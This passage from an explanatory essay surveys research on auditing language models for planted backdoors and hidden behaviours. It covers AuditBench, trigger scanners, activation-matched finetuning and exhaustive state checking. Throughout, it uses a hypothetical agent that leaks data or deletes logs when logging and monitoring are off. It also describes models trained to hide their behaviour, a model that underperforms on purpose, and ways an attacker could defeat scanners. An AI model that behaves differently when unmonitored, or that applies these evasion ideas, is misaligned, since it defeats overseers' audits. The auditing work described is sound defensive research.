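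### Known rules and ten examples

The researchers trained a third of the models to give true reasons for their answers, a third to give false reasons based on irrelevant fields, and a third to give none. The auditor is a language model that sees the answers to ten random cases, sometimes with the output of one extra tool, and writes the rule it infers. Another language model then applies this rule to 90 new cases. The table shows how often its answers matched the planted model's.

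| What the auditor had besides the ten answers | True reasons | False reasons | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8% | 73.1% | 76.4% |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient tool | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.7% |
| Plain gradients | 75.8% | 77.6% | 77.9% |
| The best of four other internal tools | 73.5% | 75.5% | 74.9% |

Stated reasons were the most useful aid when they were true, but with false ones the auditor was slightly less accurate than with the ten answers alone. That drop could be due to chance, but the auditor also named the irrelevant fields more often than random choice would explain, so the false reasons did mislead it. A real auditor wouldn't know whether her model's stated reasons were true, so she couldn't tell which column of the table applied.

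The gradient tools estimate how much a small change in each field would affect the answer. They added about 3 to 5 percentage points when the model gave false reasons or none, while the other internal tools added almost nothing. To find out why, Zhong and colleagues examined the car-buying cases. Whether a field was part of the planted rule explained 56 per cent of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but at most 2.3 per cent for the tools that did not use gradients. Those tools could detect what a case was about without showing how the model used that information.

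Every language-model auditor scored between 57 and 61 per cent on trees of depth four when it had no reasons to read, not far above guessing. Such a tree has 16 leaves, so ten random cases leave at least six without an example, and about eight on average if the leaves are equally common. A program that knew the rule was a decision tree, and took a vote among trees that fitted the examples, still scored only 58 per cent. The auditor's main problem here was therefore a lack of examples, which the right explanation language couldn't fix.

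These rules are also balanced by design. Each test divides the cases roughly in half, and 40 to 60 per cent of the answers are "yes", so *Pando* does not test rare triggers. Gradients might well miss such a trigger. Changing one bit of a wrong code has no effect on the example agent unless the other 19 bits are already right, so on ordinary requests the tool might detect no effect from any bit.

### Some hidden behaviours are much easier to find

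In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used larger models and less tidy behaviours. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, using four training methods for each, and trained the resulting 56 models not to confess. An investigating agent talked to each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if at least one was correct.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. With this tool, another language model wrote up to 100 varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text instead of as a conversation. But the gain depended on how the target had been trained. No tool added more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group of models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

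The investigator reliably found behaviours that appear in most conversations, such as flattery, and it found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that it often missed behaviours that need a particular context because it never saw them happen. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the internal tools helped.

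Making the model write the user's messages worked. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated people from different companies. On models with the weaker training against confessing, this exposed the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs when it was planted one way and 14 of 16 when it was planted the other way. In the second group, training had scored only the model's replies, but the model could still write user messages containing the condition that triggered the favouritism. Introspection adapters had failed to name ciphers that appeared only in users' messages, so this method may not always work.

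Useful evidence did not always lead to a correct guess. One model becomes increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation continues. The investigator mistook this behavior for flattery, even though a tool gave it summaries that described the behavior directly. In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator could request plain-text continuations but had to write the openings itself, it never requested any.

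Two later studies concentrate on conditional behaviour. One of them, *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), examines a model that writes insecure code when it infers that it is working with other AI agents. An auditor read 36 of the model's outputs from several conditions. When asked whether the model had a hidden conditional policy, the auditor almost always said yes, which made the question nearly useless. Asking for the trigger worked much better, as the auditor named the multi-agent setting in 9 of 10 runs on this model and in none of 10 on a clean one. The test covered only one model and one control, and the researchers had made sure that the sample included multi-agent cases.

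*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports a much worse result for models that secretly favour one person under a narrow condition. Auditors using five standard questioning techniques found nothing until they knew who the person was, and detection remained low even then. Knowing only the condition didn't help. Screening the training data worked better, but the auditor needs access to that data.

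### Summaries that list their gaps

An auditor would have less to search for if each summary came with a list of the cases it doesn't cover. Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026), in *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, built a decision tree that keeps track of some of its gaps. The tree decides what a simulated warehouse robot should do when it gets stuck, and it learns from a language model, the teacher. Every two seconds, the system does the following:

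1. It summarises the robot's situation in a report.
2. If a trusted rule covers the report, the tree gives the answer.
3. Otherwise the report goes to the teacher, whose answer becomes a new rule. The system trusts a rule once the teacher has confirmed it in more than one episode.

The system also replays past episodes without the robot's intervention to check whether the intervention was needed. If ten of a rule's interventions were unnecessary or harmful and at most one was needed, the system retires the rule and sends its cases back to the teacher. In all three runs, this removed a rule that made the robot wait for every pedestrian.

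After 200 practice layouts, the researchers disconnected the teacher and tested the trees on 20 new layouts. The trees handled 18 or 19 correctly, compared with 15 to 18 for the teacher alone. The rules produced an answer for 99 per cent of the reports, and the system counted the rest as unanswered. An auditor could ask for the unanswered reports in full and test the robot on them first.

The count can miss gaps, though. A rule starts with few conditions, and the system adds another only when an answer from the teacher contradicts the rule. Suppose someone used this method on the example agent in a laboratory that always keeps its logging on. Nothing would contradict the rule "it doesn't leak", so the rule would have no condition about logging. It would then also cover requests with logging off, and the system would count them as answered and leave that gap in the summary off the list.

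The auditor can avoid this by listing the combinations of features that her examples lack, whatever the rules cover. The agent's code, logging and monitoring give 22 true-or-false features. These form 231 pairs with four combinations each, or 924 in all. If she samples 10,000 random requests with logging always on and monitoring sometimes off, 42 combinations will be missing, all of them with logging off. Two more runs are enough to cover these:

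- logging off, monitoring on, and any code
- logging off, monitoring off, and the same code with every bit reversed

The agent leaks in the second run, and the auditor finds the leak without having suspected it. But the switches had to be among her features, and she needed permission to turn them off.

Checking pairs of features doesn't help find the trigger, which depends on 20 features at once. A list of untried codes would include the right one, along with more than a million others. The Horn learner's record of set-aside situations lists cases that Horn rules can't exclude, rather than cases missing from the sample.

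### Checking every state

If there are few possible situations, the auditor can check all of them. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does this for language models in three small simulated worlds. A program gives the model a description of the starting state and records the action it outputs. The program then does the same for every state that action could lead to, and repeats this until it finds no new states. A model checker then calculates the exact probability of a bad outcome.

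An auditor who checks every state a model can reach can't miss a behaviour just because its condition is rare. In a simple stock market, a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters could reach 691 states and had a 15 per cent probability of going bankrupt. That check took about 11 minutes, but the same check on a smaller DeepSeek model that reasons before it answers hadn't finished after five hours.

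An auditor who checks only one property can still be misled. In one task, the model has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. A Mistral model had zero probability of falling in, while the four other models fell in at least 96 per cent of the time. But the Mistral model was safe because it never left the area near the start. It could reach only four positions, which is too few for any path to the goal.

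Gross and colleagues limit the method to models that always give the same answer to the same prompt and don't remember earlier steps. If an agent's behaviour depends on its history, each history may count as a separate state. The program also describes every state with one fixed template, so a model that behaves well whenever a prompt looks like a test could pass in every state and still misbehave in use.

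Llama took about one second per run in the stock market. At that speed, one machine would need 12 days to try every code on the example agent, and about 35,000 years to try every possible 40-bit code.

### Searching for the trigger directly

An auditor can shorten the search if the model contains traces of the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that models with planted backdoors tend to memorise the examples used to plant them. Their scanner works in four steps:

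1. It gives the model only the marker that comes before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 ways. The output often includes memorised training examples.
2. It collects pieces of text that recur in this output.
3. It scores each piece by its effect on the model. With a real trigger, the model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes more predictable and unlike its usual output.
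4. It tries the ten best candidates and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed phrase, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 per cent. If the example agent had memorised training examples that contain k, this method could reduce a million candidates to ten.

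The scanner often succeeds with only part of a trigger, because many backdoors respond to an incomplete one. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only partly match the trigger, and the example agent already ignores them. They also tested mainly fixed phrases, whereas the condition "logging and monitoring are both off" can be worded in many ways. If nobody planted the behaviour, there may also be no training examples of it for the model to leak.

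Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves. Their method relies on surrogates missing rare behaviour, as does the voting defence of Christiano and colleagues. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn how the suspect model responds to it. They then run both models on new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

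One of the tested models quotes the villain Voldemort when a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mention Harry Potter don't trigger this behaviour, yet they ranked first among 518 groups of test prompts. An auditor reading the top of the list would see the theme and could try variations on it. The method also gave a strong signal for a model that underperforms on purpose, but only a modest one for political censorship in two Chinese models.

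Training the Harry Potter model to hide the difference weakened its backdoor, which then worked on fewer than half of its triggers. The researchers tested this on only that backdoor, and all their models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. They also wrote a few of the test groups to be close to a trigger, which makes the rankings look somewhat better than they would with a random collection of prompts.

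When a trigger has a meaning, other prompts are related to it, such as prompts about the same books. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find an arbitrary code from ordinary prompts, because no other prompts are related to it in this way. The difference could still be large if the test prompts happened to include k.

An auditor who suspects a leak knows the bad action but not the condition that triggers it, so she would most like to work backwards from the action to its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues attempt this by searching for a change to the model's activations that produces the action without the trigger, then comparing that change with interpretable features. They consider only triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". The method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

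### Comparing summaries in different languages

An auditor with two summaries of the same model can look for inputs on which they disagree and run the model on those inputs. At least one summary is wrong or incomplete there. Weiss and colleagues used a similar comparison between two automata to find mistakes in recurrent networks. It also helps to compare summaries in different languages, because one language may preserve information that the other tends to lose.

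Suppose one colleague distills the example agent into a decision tree, and pruning reduces the tree to a single leaf marked "never leaks". Another learns Horn rules by querying the agent and passes on two of them, that the agent never leaks while logged and that it never leaks while monitored.

The auditor has a computer search for a situation in which the Horn rules allow a leak, and it finds one where logging and monitoring are both off. The decision tree predicts no leak there. The agent leaks when she runs it once in that situation.

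This works even if the list of Horn rules is incomplete. If the second colleague had forgotten the rule "it never leaks", the agent would not have leaked in the test, and the auditor would have wasted one run. With a larger tree, she repeats the search for each leaf that predicts no leak, adding the leaf's conditions as facts. Each search is fast, because a set of Horn rules is still Horn when she adds facts that are simply true or false.

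The auditor can find the exception in a similar way. If the auditor reads the rationale "I refused because the request was harmful" as a general rule, that rule differs from the exact tree on only one of the four combinations. Running the model once on that combination shows that the tree is right.

Some comparisons need more runs. The merged automaton for the server agent gives a 2 per cent chance of deleting the logs after each clean step. Suppose the agent's self-report is "I delete the logs after 50 clean steps". The auditor can start 20 runs and stop each after ten clean steps. If the automaton were right, the chance of seeing no deletions in any of the runs would be only about 2 per cent. The real agent never deletes the logs that early, so the auditor will see no deletions, which is strong evidence for the self-report over the automaton.

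This method can miss the trigger. Suppose the tree and the Horn rules are both built from the same 10,000 random requests, none of which contains k. Both then predict that no code makes the agent drop its rules. Because they agree on every code, comparing them gives the auditor no disagreement to test.

This agreement between two very different languages is weaker evidence than she might think, because it comes from a single sample. Separate samples would hardly help, because two independent samples of 10,000 requests both miss k about 98 per cent of the time. Summaries can also miss the same thing because of their vocabulary. If neither the tree nor the rules had a feature for monitoring, the computer couldn't propose a test that turns monitoring off.

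A linear probe for "the agent is dropping its rules" could contradict both summaries, but only when somebody sent the code, because the computer can't calculate the probe's score from a list of features.
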